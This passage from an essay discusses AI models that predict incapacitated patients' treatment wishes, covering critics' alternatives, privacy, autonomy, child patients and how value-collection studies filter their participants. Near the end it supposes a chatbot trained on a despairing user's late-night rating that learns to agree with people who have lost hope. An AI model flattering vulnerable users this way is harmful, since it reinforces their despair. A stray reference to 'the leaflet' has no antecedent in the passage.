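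In their reply to critics, Earp and colleagues say that they want to find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, not predict every choice she would actually make. They would set aside irrational fears, weakness of will and temporary emotional states. If she had always refused injections because needles terrified her, they would not take this as a reason to deny her an intravenous drug she needs. This is value extrapolation, which goes beyond what the training does. A model that learns to write like the patient will learn her fear of needles along with everything else, so somebody has to specify that the fear is a defect.

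Even when a person's records show a clear pattern, it can be difficult to decide what a model should infer from it. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly a history of mistrust. If a woman wanted every possible treatment because her faith required it, the model should follow her wishes. If she wanted it because she thought doctors would give up on her too easily, correcting for her mistrust might be a mistake, since she may have been right.

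### Quoting the patient instead

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues against the whole design. If a patient's records contain clear evidence about the decision, her family should read that evidence. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing and may produce a confident answer that sounds like the patient.

Marchegiani's best example concerns changed values. Alice is badly injured in a car crash and needs life support. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from someone who is paralysed, and she often said that she agreed. Recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she kept giving her family the old answer because she feared their judgment. A model that weighs Alice's statements by how often she made them will probably predict that she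 agrees with the church.

Earp and colleagues suggested giving important sources more weight by showing them to the model more often during training. Suppose 200 of Alice's messages support the church's view and five express doubt. If each showing of a message counted equally, the designers would have to show the model each doubtful message 40 times to give the two sides equal weight. Nothing in the messages shows that 40 is the right number, and anyone who picks it has already decided how seriously to take Alice's doubts.

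Marchegiani would use AI to search the records and show the family what Alice wrote, with the date, source and recipient. The family could then see that her doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend. This is clearly better than fine-tuning for handling conflicting evidence, because fine-tuning may lose the details that explain the conflict. Designers could include dates and recipients in the training text, but it would be hard to check whether the model had used them properly.

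The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is indirect. In one email from Marchegiani's illustration, Alice tells a new colleague that her faith is a big part of who she is. The email doesn't mention life support, so a relative using a search tool has to infer what it implies. The predictor was meant to solve the problem of relying on relatives' inferences. A model might combine hundreds of small hints better than a distressed husband can, although nobody has yet shown that it does.

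Quoting a person's records also reduces their privacy, as Marchegiani admits. Alice hid her doubts from her family, and the search would show them to her parents. An independent person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. This would protect some of her secrets, but a stranger would then choose the evidence.

Some critics object to both tools because they think autonomy requires the patient to make a decision. The philosopher Marco Annoni argues that attitudes someone reveals in passing are not acts of self-determination, however accurately a program reports them. Earp and colleagues reply that we already let relatives rely on stories about what a patient once said, and that an imperfect guess based on her own values is better than none. This is a fair reason to use the evidence, but it doesn't show that an old message amounts to a decision.

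Two other commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity, and she could correct and sign it. This would meet much of Annoni's objection, because the software would only help her start, and the directive's authority would come from the moment when she read the draft and agreed to it. She might approve it too quickly, but her doctor could ask her about the answers that matter most.

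### Predicting what a child will want

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider a version that would predict a child's future wishes. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure who refused a transplant. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. If a program had predicted this, her doctors might have been tempted to operate at once.

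But she may have changed her mind partly because people let her say no. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that forcing the operation on her might have hardened her opposition, in which case acting on the prediction would have made it wrong. People can also regret a decision whichever option they choose, as when a buyer regrets one house but would have regretted the other too. In such cases, knowing that a child will have regrets does not help anyone decide.

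The proposal seems most useful for children who cannot yet decide but will be able to later. Wilkinson and colleagues think it is probably inappropriate for those who will never gain capacity, because they would have no future autonomous wishes to predict, and no one could check the prediction. For a teenager who can already decide, they suggest showing her the prediction to consider. That respects her present judgment, though the prediction may influence the preference it was meant to forecast.

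### Whose answers count, and in what state

Projects that collect values also leave out some people and moments, often for practical reasons. In the kidney study, participants reported being 18 or older. The researchers dropped sessions in which someone failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject it. They also removed unusually slow or fast answers. They then analysed only the people who had come back for at least three sessions, about a third of those who passed the checks.

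These are reasonable ways to get clean data, and they roughly resemble Rawls's filters, but they select for patience as much as for good judgment. A thoughtful woman with two jobs may drop out after the first session, while a man who is drunk or in despair can easily see that a kidney should not go to someone whose body will reject it.

The state people are in matters more when a system learns from them as they talk to it. Kanwal and Tran point out that some people come to depend on AI therapists and companions as their main support, so some of the ratings developers use to train chatbots may come from people at their lowest.

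Suppose a man tells a chatbot late at night that nothing will ever get better. One answer agrees with him, and another suggests that he call his brother. He prefers the first because the second sounds generic. A developer who trains on his rating as it stands will teach the chatbot to agree with people who have lost hope. Giving the most weight to the latest feedback is sensible when someone's values have really changed, but here it would make the problem worse.

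Ignoring his rating would avoid that harm, but it would also lose a useful complaint about the leaflet. The developer could ask him again a week later, if he had agreed to this beforehand. He might say that the advice to ring his brother was right but that he still disliked how the chatbot put it. However, the developer would first have to notice that he had been in crisis and record it, and he may not want a company to do either.
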